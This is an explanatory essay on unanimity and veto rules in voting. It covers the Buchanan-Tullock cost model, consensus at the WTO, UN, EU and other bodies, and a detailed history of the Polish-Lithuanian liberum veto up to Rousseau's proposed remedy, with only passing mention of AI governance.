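# Unanimity Rules in Practice: The Liberum Veto, the UN Security Council, the EU Council and the WTO, and What They Suggest for AI

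## What is a unanimity rule, and what is it meant to protect?

Under a unanimity rule, a proposal passes only if no voting member votes against it. Some proposals for artificial intelligence would let an international AI body, or a very powerful AI system, act only when everyone concerned agreed. Parliaments and international organisations have used such rules for centuries, and their history is the main evidence of how the rules work in practice.

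### Unanimity, consensus and veto

Under a unanimity rule, a proposal usually passes if no member votes against it, even if half the members abstain. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "unanimous", that everybody is in favour. Some bodies have a stricter rule that requires every member to vote yes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members negotiate the rules of world trade, defines consensus as a decision taken without a vote because no member present formally objects. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Payton, 2010) calls the pure form strict consensus, in which one firm opponent can stop a decision, just as under a unanimity rule. NATO acts only by consensus, so in 2011 Turkey was able to hold up planning for the air campaign in Libya by withholding its agreement. The two rules differ in that a vote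 puts a reluctant member's position on record, while consensus lets that member allow a decision through by staying silent.

Other bodies use the word "consensus" more loosely. The statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency counts its members as having reached consensus if no more than two of them object. In the UN General Assembly, where states adopt roughly three-quarters of resolutions without a vote, states that want to abstain can be enough to cause a vote. Payton's example is a resolution on an International Atomic Energy Agency report, which the Assembly adopted by 146 votes to none with five abstentions.

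An objector in the General Assembly gains little, because the UN Charter lets the majority go on to vote. Payton argues that members of many organisations bargain this way, knowing how a vote would turn out if one were held. Switching from consensus to voting can be hard, though. At the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea in the 1970s, delegates could vote on a matter of substance only after deciding, by a two-thirds majority, that all efforts at consensus had failed.

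A veto is one member's power to stop a decision that the others support. Under a unanimity rule every member has a veto, but in some bodies only a few do. A substantive resolution of the fifteen-member UN Security Council needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, so only those five can each block a resolution alone. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), richer countries have more votes, and changes to the founding articles need 85% of the total. The United States in effect has a veto over these changes because it holds enough votes to block them alone (Forethought, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, 2026). This informal overview is part of the research group's series on whether governments should develop advanced AI together.

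### What happens if nobody agrees

The default outcome is what happens under the rules if members agree on nothing. Usually nothing changes, so an old law stays in force or a tax stays at its current rate. A member who likes the default can secure it by rejecting every alternative, so the choice of default determines whom a unanimity rule favours. WTO members automatically adopt a dispute panel's ruling unless they reach a consensus against it. This lets the country that won the case block the ruling's rejection, whereas under ordinary consensus the country that lost could block its adoption.

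A unanimity rule therefore cannot spare everyone from living under an arrangement they reject. Suppose a farmer lives downstream of a mill that pollutes the water. If closing the mill requires everyone's agreement, the miller can refuse and leave the farmer with dirty water, but if running it requires everyone's agreement, the farmer can refuse and the miller loses a livelihood. Rae (1975), in a critique of consent as a political ideal, even calls decision by universal consent logically unattainable, because people remain somewhat exposed to others' authority under any rule.

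### The case for requiring everyone's agreement

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made the classic economic argument for unanimity in an 1896 essay on just taxation. He wanted parliaments to vote on each item of spending together with the taxes that would pay for it, and to pass both only with near-unanimous support.

Suppose that three villages are considering a bridge that costs 90 and is worth 60 to the largest village, 40 to the middle one and 20 to the smallest. Equal shares of 30 would leave the smallest village 10 worse off, but a majority would still build the bridge. Under unanimity the villages would have to share the bill differently, and all of them would gain if they paid 45, 30 and 15. If the bridge were instead worth 50, 35 and nothing, its total value of 85 would be less than its cost, and no division of the bill would win over all three. With equal shares, though, the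 first two villages would still gain and could outvote the third. Unanimity in Wicksell's sense therefore tests whether a project is worth its cost as well as protecting the smallest village, since the bill for any project worth more than it costs can be shared in a way that leaves nobody worse off.

The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this idea into a general theory of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They saw politics as a form of exchange. A market trade goes ahead only if both sides accept it, and, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains, unanimity is the voting rule that makes politics fully analogous to market exchange. Any weaker rule allows some people to impose burdens on others who never agreed to them.

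### Two costs and a minimum

Buchanan and Tullock nevertheless did not recommend unanimity for everyday government. They asked which rule a person would choose for a group without knowing which side of its future votes they would be on, and answered by weighing two kinds of cost.

External costs are the losses that other people's decisions impose on you. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter that sets out the model, gives the example of a town that pays for its roads out of property tax and repairs any street when a resident asks. Each resident weighs the whole benefit of a smooth street against only a small part of its cost, so everyone orders too many repairs and everyone's taxes go up. Requiring half the town to approve each order would reduce the waste, and requiring the whole town to approve would eliminate it, because no resident would agree to a deal that cost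 them more than they gained from it.

Decision costs are the time, effort and concessions needed to reach agreement. A person deciding alone has almost none, and in a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock grant that there is therefore some truth in the belief that dictatorships are efficient. The costs rise with the share of the group that must agree, most steeply as that share nears 100%. If any sixty of a hundred members are enough, the organisers can replace someone who asks for too much, but they can't if all hundred must agree. The smallest village in the bridge example can then say that the bridge is worth nothing to it and hold out for a free one.

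Call the required share *s*, the external costs *E(s)* and the decision costs *D(s)*. *E* falls to zero when *s* reaches 100%, and *D* climbs all the way. Their sum is lowest where a small increase in the required share saves exactly as much in external costs as it adds in decision costs, that is, where −*E′(s)* = *D′(s)*. Buchanan and Tullock left the curves general, but invented numbers show the shape. Let *E(s)* = 108(1 − *s*)² and *D(s)* = 32*s*³:

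| Share that must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.75 | 0.5 | 61.25 |
| 50% | 27 | 4 | 31 |
| 75% | 6.75 | 13.5 | 20.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The best rule here is a three-quarters majority. If the harm from bad decisions were ten times as great, the best rule would be a majority of about 96%. A person choosing rules on this basis would want something close to unanimity where a wrong decision could ruin someone, and a much looser rule for routine business. The model gives no special standing to a bare majority.

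In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock qualify the zero in the bottom row. Unanimity eliminates the costs that the group's decisions impose, but not the costs of its failure to act, such as dirt left in the farmer's stream that joint action would have removed.

The model leaves out another weakness, which concerns what members know. The World Economic Forum (2015) gave the example of the EU's handling of the conflict in Ukraine. The governments broadly share an aim, but each has its own information about how to achieve it, and a good voting rule would bring that information out. Consensus does this badly, and so does unanimity unless members can abstain without blocking a decision.

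Jury theory explains why. Suppose twelve members, each with private evidence that is right four times in five, vote on a proposal that is as likely to be sound as not. A doubter's vote changes the result only if the other eleven all vote yes. If those eleven were voting on their own evidence, the odds that the proposal is sound would be about a million to one, even after counting the doubter's evidence. It therefore makes sense for the doubter to vote yes anyway. When everyone reasons like this, yes votes stop carrying information. Talking beforehand would help, but governments with their own interests at stake are hard to believe, and some of what they know is classified.

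### Why sovereign states ask for it

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply the two-cost reasoning to organizations of states, calling Buchanan and Tullock's external costs "exploitation costs". They expect states with similar interests to accept looser voting rules, since a majority of similar states will rarely want something that badly hurts the others. They expect the same of states that put more weight on the future, which they think are mostly the richer ones.

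Posner and Sykes judge all existing voting systems unsatisfactory. They attribute this more to an intellectual difficulty than to the selfishness of great powers, because nobody has found an obvious way to let a group decide efficiently and also protect each member's legitimate interests. They propose quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1 and ten votes cost 100. A country that cares intensely about one question could outweigh several that care little, without holding a veto over everything. Posner and Sykes concede that the idea may be too unusual for any organisation to adopt soon.

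States also differ from townspeople in that nobody can make them obey. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, by the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, models this problem. In a simplified version, a country has lost a vote, and carrying out the decision would leave it 10 units worse off. If it refuses, the majority system collapses and the members fall back on unanimity, which is worth 1 unit a year less to that country. If the country values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's, the future benefits of obeying are worth δ/(1 − δ). It obeys only if they are worth at least 10, which requires a δ of about 0.91 or more. Governments that give the future less weight will defy the vote, so the members do better to require unanimity from the start. No country then has to carry out a decision it opposed, though a country may still agree to a joint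 effort and leave the work to others.

In Maggi and Morelli's model, the more similar members' preferences are, the easier it is to sustain majority voting, in line with Posner and Sykes. One might instead expect like-minded countries to choose unanimity, since it would have few drawbacks for them.

A veto can also decide whether a state joins at all. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, model an organisation with a dominant core and a group of weaker members. Suppose membership is worth 10 to each side, and the weaker side loses 5 if it leaves without a legal right to do so. Without protection, the core can push through policies that shift 15 from the weaker side to itself, leaving the weaker side at −5 and no better off by quitting. A free right to leave limits the transfer to 10. A veto prevents any transfer, so both sides keep their 10. Weak states that foresee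 this will usually insist on a veto or an exit clause before they sign.

The founding treaties fit the argument. Exit clauses appear in 41% of organisations that decide by unanimity, 57% of those that decide by majority and 77% of those that give some members more votes than others. Founders thus tend to use vetoes and exit clauses as substitutes, though the figures don't prove why. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, an essay on the same research, adds that vetoes have helped keep dissatisfied states from leaving, and that powers now losing influence have begun to use them for extortion.

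Strong states also want this insurance when they expect to lose votes. At the Law of the Sea conference, the developing countries held most of the votes and favoured a simple majority rule. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Economic Community pressed for consensus and got it, because a treaty on the oceans without the main maritime powers would have been worth little. Payton claims that, in general, whoever expects to be in the minority asks for consensus, however powerful they are outside the negotiations.

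### How the odds change with size

Decision costs depend heavily on the number of members. Suppose each member accepts a proposal with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* members accept is then 0.98 to the power *n*. The last column below shows the chance that a proposal passes under a rule that tolerates two objections, like the renewable energy agency's.

| Members | Passes if nobody may object | Passes if two may object |
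|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | over 99% |
| 27 (the EU) | 58% | 98% |
| 166 (the WTO) | 3.5% | 35% |
| 200 | under 2% | 24% |

For a proposal to have an even chance of unanimous approval among 166 members, each would have to accept it with a probability of about 99.6%. At that probability, a rule requiring 90% of them to agree would almost never block a proposal.

In practice, a government that drafts a proposal sounds out the others, and when it learns that one of them will object, it rewrites the text, offers something in return or quietly drops the idea. Formal defeats are therefore rare, and their number is a poor measure of how much the rule has prevented. Members also don't decide independently. If the 27 EU countries formed three blocs of nine, with the members of each bloc always voting alike, and each bloc had a 98% chance of approving a proposal, it would pass 94% of the time.

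Bargaining can also make agreement less likely. A member that knows its consent is required may refuse a proposal it would otherwise accept in order to win a concession on an unrelated matter, a tactic known as linkage. Even when members do agree, the rewritten text may do much less than the original and so change very little.

### How common the rule is

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) records the voting rules of 266 international organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. For each, it uses the rule that the founders gave the highest body for ordinary matters of substance. Daßler and colleagues dropped a few cases and added some founded up to 2014, for a total of 264. Of these, 94 (36%) began with unanimity, among them the Arctic Council and the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries. Another 122 (46%) began with majority voting, and 48 (18%) with weighted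 voting, in which some members have more votes than others.

Organisations with more founding members are less likely to choose unanimity, as the arithmetic would suggest. Blake and Payton estimate that the chance is roughly even with about five founders, about one in four with fifteen, and close to zero with more than forty. They also estimate that dealing with security raises the likelihood of unanimity by 48 percentage points, and that dealing with economic affairs (excluding banks and commodity organisations) raises it by 36. They attribute this to governments keeping a veto where their survival or prosperity is at stake. Banks and funds strongly favour weighted voting because they need their largest contributors to join.

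These figures describe the formal rule at the founding, and practice can differ widely from it. The WTO counts as a majority organisation in this data because its agreement provides for majority votes, but its members almost always decide by consensus instead. Strict consensus is therefore more widespread among large organisations than the table of founding rules suggests. *Who performs better?* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) surveyed about a thousand delegates to some fifty organisations. According to Forethought's summary of the results, delegates rated their organisation's ability to solve problems lower where it decided by consensus.

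## How did the liberum veto work, and did it bring down Poland-Lithuania?

Poland-Lithuania was a large state in eastern Europe, formed in 1569 when the Kingdom of Poland and the Grand Duchy of Lithuania joined under one elected king and one parliament, the Sejm. From the middle of the 17th century, a single deputy could use the liberum veto (Latin for "free veto") to end the Sejm's session and cancel everything it had agreed. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the whole country among themselves, and many historians have blamed the veto.

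### The Sejm and its instructions

The Sejm consisted of the king, a Senate and a Chamber of Deputies. The king appointed the Senate's members for life, and there were about 150 of them, including 16 Catholic bishops. Nobles, who made up less than a tenth of the population, elected the deputies at local assemblies called sejmiks ("little sejms"). The chamber had 170 deputies in 1569 and more than 230 by the 1760s.

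An ordinary Sejm met every two years for six weeks. *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research* (Czapliński, 1970) describes its order of business. The deputies chose a speaker, called the marshal, and joined the senators to hear a chancellor present the king's plans. The senators gave their opinions, and then the two chambers separated while the deputies drafted laws. In the last days the chambers reunited to adopt the drafts in the king's presence.

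Each sejmik gave its deputies written instructions. Perłakowski (2021), in *Between Liberty and Crisis*, distinguishes full power, which let a deputy accept what the king and Senate proposed, from limited power, which let him accept it only on stated conditions. In the 16th century deputies often departed from their instructions. By the late 17th century they mostly saw themselves as agents of their own sejmik and had become much harder to persuade.

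Unanimity began as a custom. Zielińska's essay on how the veto grew, *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, describes several ways the Sejm reached agreement in the early 16th century. Sometimes the doubters came round or asked their electors for consent, and sometimes they remained unconvinced but fell silent, so the proposal passed. Deputies whose instructions flatly forbade a measure rarely gave way. If a province held out, the law applied only to the provinces that had agreed to it. Historians disagree about whether the Sejm also took decisions by majority. Konstanty Grzybowski, whose research Czapliński summarises, thought that majority decisions were becoming more common in the 16th century, while Zielińska holds that the Sejm never developed a majority principle. The records may not settle this, because a minority that gave way in silence looks much the same in them as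 one that lost a vote.

For some time an objection removed only the law it was aimed at. A diarist at the Sejm of 1611 wrote that "those contradicted were crossed out and torn, and those unopposed stood". By two in the morning 140 laws were left, and the deputies went home. In 1638 two deputies opposed some laws that another diarist thought very necessary, and the Sejm dropped those laws and passed the rest. Czapliński thinks the veto would have done far less damage if this practice had lasted.

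The nobles wanted more than a majority because the king could buy votes with the offices and leases of profitable estates he controlled. Czapliński studied some twenty sejms of the period and concluded that a king could nearly always buy a majority this way. Robert Walpole later used similar methods to manage the British Parliament. Nobles also feared that their kings, several of them foreigners, meant to take away their liberties. In 1606, after Sigismund III openly called for an end to unanimity, part of the nobility rebelled. According to Zielińska, nobles reasoned that if the king could corrupt everyone else, a lone objector might be the only honest man in the chamber, so his objection deserved respect.

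### How one objection ended a session

By the late 17th century a deputy could halt the Sejm by declaring that he did not allow it to continue, or by saying the Latin *sisto activitatem*, "I stop the activity". The chamber then became "passive", and those present could keep talking but could not decide anything. According to Kucharski (2019), *„Seym ten bez początku zaczął się, bez końca kończy się”*, custom then required the marshal to try to stop the objector at the door and, if he failed, to send a delegation to the man's lodgings to negotiate.

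The historian Mindaugas Šapoka, in ldkistorija.lt's *Liberum veto*, describes the objector's friends hurrying him out of the hall, beyond the reach of persuasion and threats, while the majority searched the city for him and even posted guards at the gates. Business resumed if he relented. Otherwise, the marshal led the deputies to take their leave of the king, and the session ended.

One objection could undo a whole session's work because the Sejm's laws had come to pass or fail together. Suppose the deputies had agreed on forty laws and one deputy objected to the forty-first. In 1611 the forty would have stood, but under the later practice they would all have failed. A deputy who disliked a single tax could therefore threaten forty laws he did not object to.

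That threat was useful for bargaining. Kołodziej (2019), in *Parlamentaryzm doby Jana III Sobieskiego*, a study of parliament under John III Sobieski (king from 1674 to 1696), finds that most objections were tactical and not meant to end the session. Many were used to hold up one matter in order to press a demand on another. In 1683 the deputies did nothing from 30 January to 8 February while they waited for the king to fill vacant offices. In 1685 some Lithuanians refused for weeks to begin work in Warsaw, because the law had promised that session to the Lithuanian town of Grodno.

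The other deputies could shout down a lone objector or even chase him out of the circle, so an effective objection needed a group of deputies behind it and often some senators too. Šapoka adds that rank mattered, since the Vilnius deputies sat at the front and commanded attention, while the chamber could fail to hear an objection from the Minsk deputies at the back.

The six-week limit also helped obstructors, because a session could run longer only if nobody opposed the extension. Sessions under John III often lasted more than three months, and any deputy could end one by opposing an extension, without having to object to a law. A 1679 law banned sittings by candlelight, so deputies who wanted to continue after sunset debated in the dark. In 1746, protests against a proposal to bring in candles ended a session that the opposition had already dragged out for six weeks.

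### From Siciński to sessions that never began

Many accounts date the liberum veto to 1652, when Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Lithuania, refused to let the Sejm continue past its legal term. Czapliński, who wrote a book on the two Sejms of that year, calls this the first time one deputy's veto broke up a session. Others, including Šapoka, date it to 1669, when Adam Olizar, a deputy from Kiev, stopped a Sejm in Kraków before its term ended.

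The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a veto. Siciński did not reject any law, and by custom, extending a session already required general consent. But the Sejm of 1652 dispersed without enacting anything, and the chamber had accepted that one deputy's refusal was enough to block an extension. The right of dissent, until then a custom, entered written law in 1669 and 1673.

Objections then came earlier and earlier in the session. In 1688 the Sejm broke up before it had even elected a marshal. The shock led the next successful Sejm, in 1690, to write down the chamber's order of business, but this achieved little because a deputy could object to each step in turn.

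The Sejm of 1698 was the most extreme case. The new king, Augustus II, who also ruled Saxony, had called it to reconcile the country after a disputed election. On the first day a deputy from Vitebsk read out his instructions in full, and at least four other Lithuanians did the same. Their sejmiks wanted a "mounted sejm", a mass meeting of armed nobles, and had ordered them to wreck this one unconditionally. The deputies had sworn to do so on the first day, and they told the king that they risked losing their property, their honour and perhaps their lives if they went home without doing it.

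Earlier objectors had at least claimed to want something the Sejm could grant, but these deputies wanted there to be no Sejm. The marshal saw no hope and kept trying to close the session. The king's supporters held it open for thirteen days, arguing that an objection only suspended business until the final stage. The king received the objectors and had senators argue with them, and when they would not give in, he agreed to give them a document to take home. Kucharski considers the protest contrary to the whole purpose of a deputy's mandate, and concludes that once the chamber had accepted it, no limit on the veto was possible.

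### How many sejms failed

The table below shows by reign how the problem grew. Its first five rows use Zielińska's figures. The row for Augustus III counts the sejms that Perłakowski describes one by one.

| King | Sejms | Broken up or ended without laws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigismund III (1587–1632) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Władysław IV (1632–48) | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| John Casimir (1648–68) | 20 | 7 | 35% |
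| Michael (1669–73) | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| John III (1674–96) | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Augustus II (1697–1733) | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Augustus III (1733–63) | 14 | 13 | 93% |

Historians disagree about individual cases. Czapliński counts five broken sejms under Sigismund III instead of six. Zielińska says only one sejm passed laws between the Battle of Vienna in 1683 and John III's death, but Kołodziej cites laws from both 1685 and 1690.

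By commonly cited counts, 53 of about 150 sejms from 1573 to 1763 passed no laws, and the liberum veto broke up 32 of those 53. The second count comes from the historian Jacek Jędruch. Czapliński finds that 11 sejms passed no laws between 1572 and 1652, before the veto of a single deputy had taken hold. That leaves about 42 failures in the following century, when roughly half of all sejms failed. The veto accounts for about three-quarters of those 42.

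The others failed in different ways. In December 1693 the king never reached Warsaw and the deputies went home after a day. In 1728 Augustus II called off the Sejm because he was gravely ill. Some failures are hard to classify because opponents often talked until time ran out and never had to object formally. Perłakowski thinks this kind of obstruction, the *liberum rumpo* or "free right to break up", did more harm than the veto itself, and he puts the failures of 1738, 1740 and 1744 in this category. A historian who includes such cases will count more than 32.

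Under Augustus III the Sejm passed almost no laws. The Sejm of 1736, which ended a civil war over his succession, did pass laws, but none of the next twelve did. The last four, between 1758 and 1762, each lasted ten days or less. In 1762 Stanisław Poniatowski broke up the Sejm because, he said, the son of the king's chief minister held noble status illegally. Two years later Poniatowski became king and had to govern with the same parliament.

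### Who paid, and for what

Polish and Lithuanian magnates, the few families who owned enormous estates, were the first to control other men's vetoes. After the wars of the mid-17th century, many ordinary nobles were poor and came to depend on them. The magnates feared a stronger king and a Sejm that would favour their rivals. Their clients shouted the objections in the chamber, and the magnates arranged for sejmiks to issue demands that deputies had to press even if this broke up the Sejm. In 1754 the Czartoryski family, which had earlier supported reform, helped break up a session because the Sejm might have cancelled their share in the division of a great estate.

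Foreign governments then found that they could buy influence in this system. Under John III, deputies received allowances too small to live on during months of debate. Kołodziej reports that archives in Berlin, Paris and Vienna hold payment lists naming very many deputies and senators, most of whom took money from anyone who offered it. Public opinion still severely condemned bribery, and accusations of taking foreign money caused outrage.

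Russia became the main buyer after its victory over Sweden at Poltava in 1709. Foreign envoys could exploit quarrels in the Sejm but could not always create them. In Perłakowski's account, Augustus II wanted to bring Poland-Lithuania into an alliance against Russia that Saxony had signed in Vienna in January 1719. The Russian and Prussian envoys turned to the hetmans, the commanders of the Polish and Lithuanian armies, who resented a recent reduction of their powers. Deputies raised the hetmans' grievance in the Sejm of 1719–20, the session collapsed, and the country stayed out of the alliance. The next two sejms failed in the same way. In 1724, however, Augustus reached an agreement with the hetmans and the Sejm passed laws. It did so again in 1726 because the Russian and Prussian envoys failed to work together.

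France joined in around 1729. It wanted to keep Augustus's son from inheriting the throne, so its diplomats held to the principle that every Sejm under the Saxon kings should fail. Russia and Prussia had a more lasting interest in failed Sejms, because when a Sejm failed, taxes and the army stayed as they were, and the army was very small. The two powers agreed in 1720 to protect the Polish constitution, including the veto, and repeated the pledge in a secret article of their 1764 alliance. In 1738 and 1744, when Sejms were to vote on a larger army and the taxes to pay for it, Russia worked to prevent the reform, and both sessions dispersed without passing a law.

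### The price of a no and the price of a yes

An example with invented figures shows why blocking a law was so cheap. Suppose that the chamber has 170 deputies, all in favour of a larger army, and that any of them will change sides for 1,000 gold coins. Under unanimity, an envoy can stop the law for 1,000 coins. Under majority voting, the envoy would need 85,000 to win over 85 deputies and force a tie. To be sure of passing the law under unanimity, the king has to satisfy all 170 deputies, and any deputy he has paid can come back and ask for more.

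Even a chamber of mostly honest deputies would be vulnerable to bribery. If 99 deputies in 100 could not be bought at any price, a chamber of 170 would still have an 82% chance of containing at least one who could. Breaking up a session took more than a single bribe, since a lone deputy could not hold out without powerful friends, but those friends were often magnates who already wanted the session to fail and needed only encouragement. The same arithmetic explains why holdouts raise decision costs in Buchanan and Tullock's account, except that here the person profiting from the holdout was outside the group.

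### Ways round the veto

The most important workaround was the confederation, a sworn league of nobles whose assemblies decided by majority vote. Nobles formed confederations when there was no king and in times of war or revolt. If a Sejm met under a confederation, one deputy could not stop it. In 1696, after a deputy named Horodyński broke up the Sejm that was meant to arrange a royal election, the other deputies formed a confederation almost at once and carried on.

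Poland-Lithuania spent nearly fifteen years under a confederation between 1702 and 1717. This ended with the "Silent Sejm" of 1717, a one-day meeting that adopted a settlement negotiated over several months between Augustus II and nobles who had risen against his Saxon troops. The settlement gave the army a permanent budget for the first time and limited the powers of the hetmans and the sejmiks. Perłakowski rejects the claim, found in many popular histories, that Russian soldiers surrounded the building and the Russian envoy forbade anyone to speak, because the negotiators had shut the envoy out of the final talks. He considers the Silent Sejm the most important reform of the Saxon period. But the budget provided for only 24,000 soldiers, and the actual army was smaller.

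Reformers did not confederate every Sejm after that. Some considered it in the 1740s, but according to Zielińska the neighbouring powers threatened war if they did. A confederation was also risky at home, because the nobles who stayed outside might form a rival one, as had happened in 1703. That year the Sejm in Lublin removed several deputies from the western province of Greater Poland, and the remaining members worked efficiently and voted to enlarge the army to almost 50,000 men. The province's nobles then formed a confederation against the Sejm's decisions, and many of them went over to the invading Swedish army.

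The king could also govern through councils of senators, which decided by majority. Historians have found records of 74 meetings under John III, or three to four a year. Under the Saxon kings the councils dealt with the army, diplomacy, finance and the courts, and for long stretches they were probably the only central body that worked well. But the councils could not replace the Sejm as a lawmaker, and their decisions needed its approval. In 1680 John III tried to use an enlarged council to prepare an alliance against the Turks, but it broke up without a result.

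Much of the remaining work fell to the sejmiks, the provincial assemblies. They already chose the tax collectors and managed the pay of the army units assigned to their province, and late in John III's reign some began to vote taxes themselves after a Sejm had failed. By law only the king could summon them, so they adjourned instead of closing and met repeatedly on one royal summons, sometimes for more than a year. The state kept functioning, but tax decisions slipped from one meeting to the next and soldiers waited months for their pay. Sejmiks could also be broken up. Opponents did this to the assembly of Poznań and Kalisz, one of the most important in the country, so often that it had no deputies at three of John III's sejms.

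### Reform, guarantee and abolition

Between 1760 and 1763 the priest and educational reformer Stanisław Konarski published a four-volume attack on the veto, *On an Effective Way of Conducting Debates*. Zielińska calls it a mortal blow. When Augustus III died, the Czartoryski family used a confederation and Russian support to put their relative Poniatowski on the throne, and in 1764 a confederated Sejm began to reform the state. Andrzej Zamoyski, a future chancellor, urged the Sejm to abolish the veto entirely. He argued that nobles had tolerated the breaking of sejms only because they feared that foreign-born kings would buy majorities. The Sejm did not abolish the veto, but over the next two years it introduced majority voting for most economic and tax matters.

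In 1766 the reformers tried to go further, but the Russian and Prussian envoys forced them to stop. The following year Catherine II of Russia demanded equal political rights for Protestant and Orthodox nobles. Her ambassador, Nikolai Repnin, surrounded Warsaw with troops and had two bishops and two other leading opponents arrested and deported to Russia. The Sejm of 1767–68 then gave way and accepted a treaty in which Russia guaranteed the constitution. It also adopted "cardinal laws" that nobody could change, which kept majority rule for economic business but protected the veto on matters of state. Because this Sejm was confederated, it could use a majority vote to protect the veto from later majorities.

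The partitions followed the same pattern. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to take almost a third of the country, and they wanted the Sejm to ratify the loss. A single deputy could have blocked ratification in an ordinary Sejm, so the three powers had the Sejm of 1773 meet under a confederation, where the veto did not apply. They also backed it with troops and paid deputies from a common fund. Tadeusz Rejtan, one of the few who resisted, lay down in the doorway to try to keep the others from leaving the chamber.

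The Four-Year Sejm of 1788–92 was also confederated, and reformers used its majority rule for their own ends. While Russia was fighting the Turks, the Sejm voted to raise the army to 100,000 men and rejected the Russian guarantee. The constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the liberum veto and banned confederations. It introduced majority voting, with a three-quarters majority for some important matters. The reformers put it to the Sejm before many opponents had returned from their Easter holiday.

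Russia invaded the next year to support a confederation of Poles who opposed the constitution. In 1793 a confederated Sejm met in Grodno to approve a second partition, with Russian soldiers around the castle. When the treaty with Prussia came up, the deputies refused to speak and sat in silence through the night, until the marshal ruled that silence meant consent. Deputies had traditionally stayed silent as a courtesy to the majority, but at Grodno silence was the only protest left to them. The third partition in 1795 ended the state.

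Foreign powers thus controlled votes under majority rule as well, but passing a law required troops in the capital, whereas blocking one had taken only a few deputies and some money. The veto could have denied them lawful ratification of the partitions in 1773 and 1793, but it could not have kept them from taking the land, which their armies already held.

### Did the veto bring the country down?

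The traditional argument is that the veto prevented the Sejm from paying for an army, and that a country without an army could not survive between Russia, Prussia and Austria. Władysław Konopczyński's history of the veto, published in 1918 and translated into French in 1930, long shaped how western historians saw the matter. In 1740 Prussia had perhaps a fifth of Poland-Lithuania's population but kept about 80,000 soldiers, over three times as many as the Silent Sejm had provided for.

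The dates are a problem for this argument. The Cossack uprising in Ukraine began in 1648, four years before Siciński's objection. Russian and Swedish invasions followed in 1654 and 1655, and the wars may have killed a quarter of the population or more. Zielińska holds that the wars impoverished ordinary nobles, which helped make them dependent on magnates. If so, the wars weakened the state directly and also helped produce the men who broke up its parliament, and the veto was partly a symptom of the state's decline.

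Russia could also get its way without the veto. In 1733 the nobles elected Stanisław Leszczyński as king, and about 60,000 Russian soldiers invaded and installed Augustus III instead. Šapoka therefore doubts that abolishing the veto earlier would have saved the state. An effective parliament would not have appeared overnight, and a stronger Sejm might have weakened the king even more. Šapoka also argues that the sejmiks did much to make up for the broken sessions.

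Perłakowski likewise objects to treating the Saxon-era Sejm as mere anarchy, and sees the veto as one foundation of the nobles' right to speak freely. On this account, many nobles wanted above all a Sejm that would not pass harmful laws, and no political force of the time was pressing for majority voting. If so, majority rule might have changed little, because the majority did not want the Sejm to do much.

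That view seems to understate the veto's harm in one respect. The Sejm of 1736 set up commissions to plan a larger army, and the Polish one produced a plan that several later sejms discussed. Sejmiks and senate councils could not have carried it out, because it needed national taxes. Perłakowski himself calls the sejms of 1738 to 1748 the last chance for reform, and blames its loss on the Potocki family's opposition and, probably more, on Russian hostility. The Potockis and Russia both blocked reform mainly by making sessions fail. The Sejm of 1788 shows what a majority could do once it was able to vote, and Russia's likely response can be seen in the invasion of 1792.

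The veto probably did not cause the partitions by itself, but it let Russia keep its neighbour weak for half a century with very little effort. Without it, Russia would have had to choose between tolerating a stronger Poland-Lithuania and fighting to prevent one. It might well have fought, as it did in 1733 and 1792. Reform would have had the best chance before 1709, while Russia did not yet dominate the country, but the nobles were then still much more afraid of their own king.

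Roháč (2008), in *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic*, links the unanimity rule to the country's religious divisions. Buchanan and Tullock's model suggests a reason for the link. In the 16th century the nobility included Catholics, Lutherans, Calvinists and Orthodox, and a majority of any faith could have done ruinous harm to the rest, so a very demanding rule made sense. As most nobles became Catholic, this danger shrank, but agreement was no easier to reach. The same rule would then have been reasonable in 1573 and far too strict by 1700. In other work, Roháč credits the republic's institutions more broadly with protecting the nobles' freedom and property, making room for religious diversity and restraining the king.

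The history of toleration only partly fits this. Its main guarantee, the Warsaw Confederation of 1573, came from a confederation, and nearly all the bishops refused to sign it. In 1658 the Sejm ordered the Polish Brethren, a small church that rejected the Trinity, to convert or leave, despite the protest of a deputy who belonged to the church. The settlement of 1717 also restricted Protestants. The veto did little for the minorities who had most to fear from a majority, perhaps because an objector needed powerful friends and they had few.

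Some contemporaries thought that religious intolerance had done more damage than the veto. *Czynniki wyznaniowe w rozbiorach Rzeczypospolitej* (Butterwick, 2024), a study of religion's part in the partitions, opens with a deputy who told the Sejm in April 1791 that the country had suffered many disasters since it forgot the old promise of peace between the faiths. He had some grounds, as the treatment of Protestant and Orthodox nobles was Catherine II's reason for intervening in 1767.

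### Rousseau's remedy and Calhoun's defence

Around 1771 Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote his *Considerations on the Government of Poland* at the request of a Polish noble whose confederation was then fighting the Russians. He thought the veto was a fine right that had become an instrument of oppression, and proposed keeping it only for fundamental laws. Other decisions would need majorities that varied with their importance, for example three-quarters for legislation, two-thirds for affairs of state and a bare majority for elections and routine business. This is close to what follows from Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning. Rousseau also wanted to keep confederations, which he admired for having saved the republic in emergencies.

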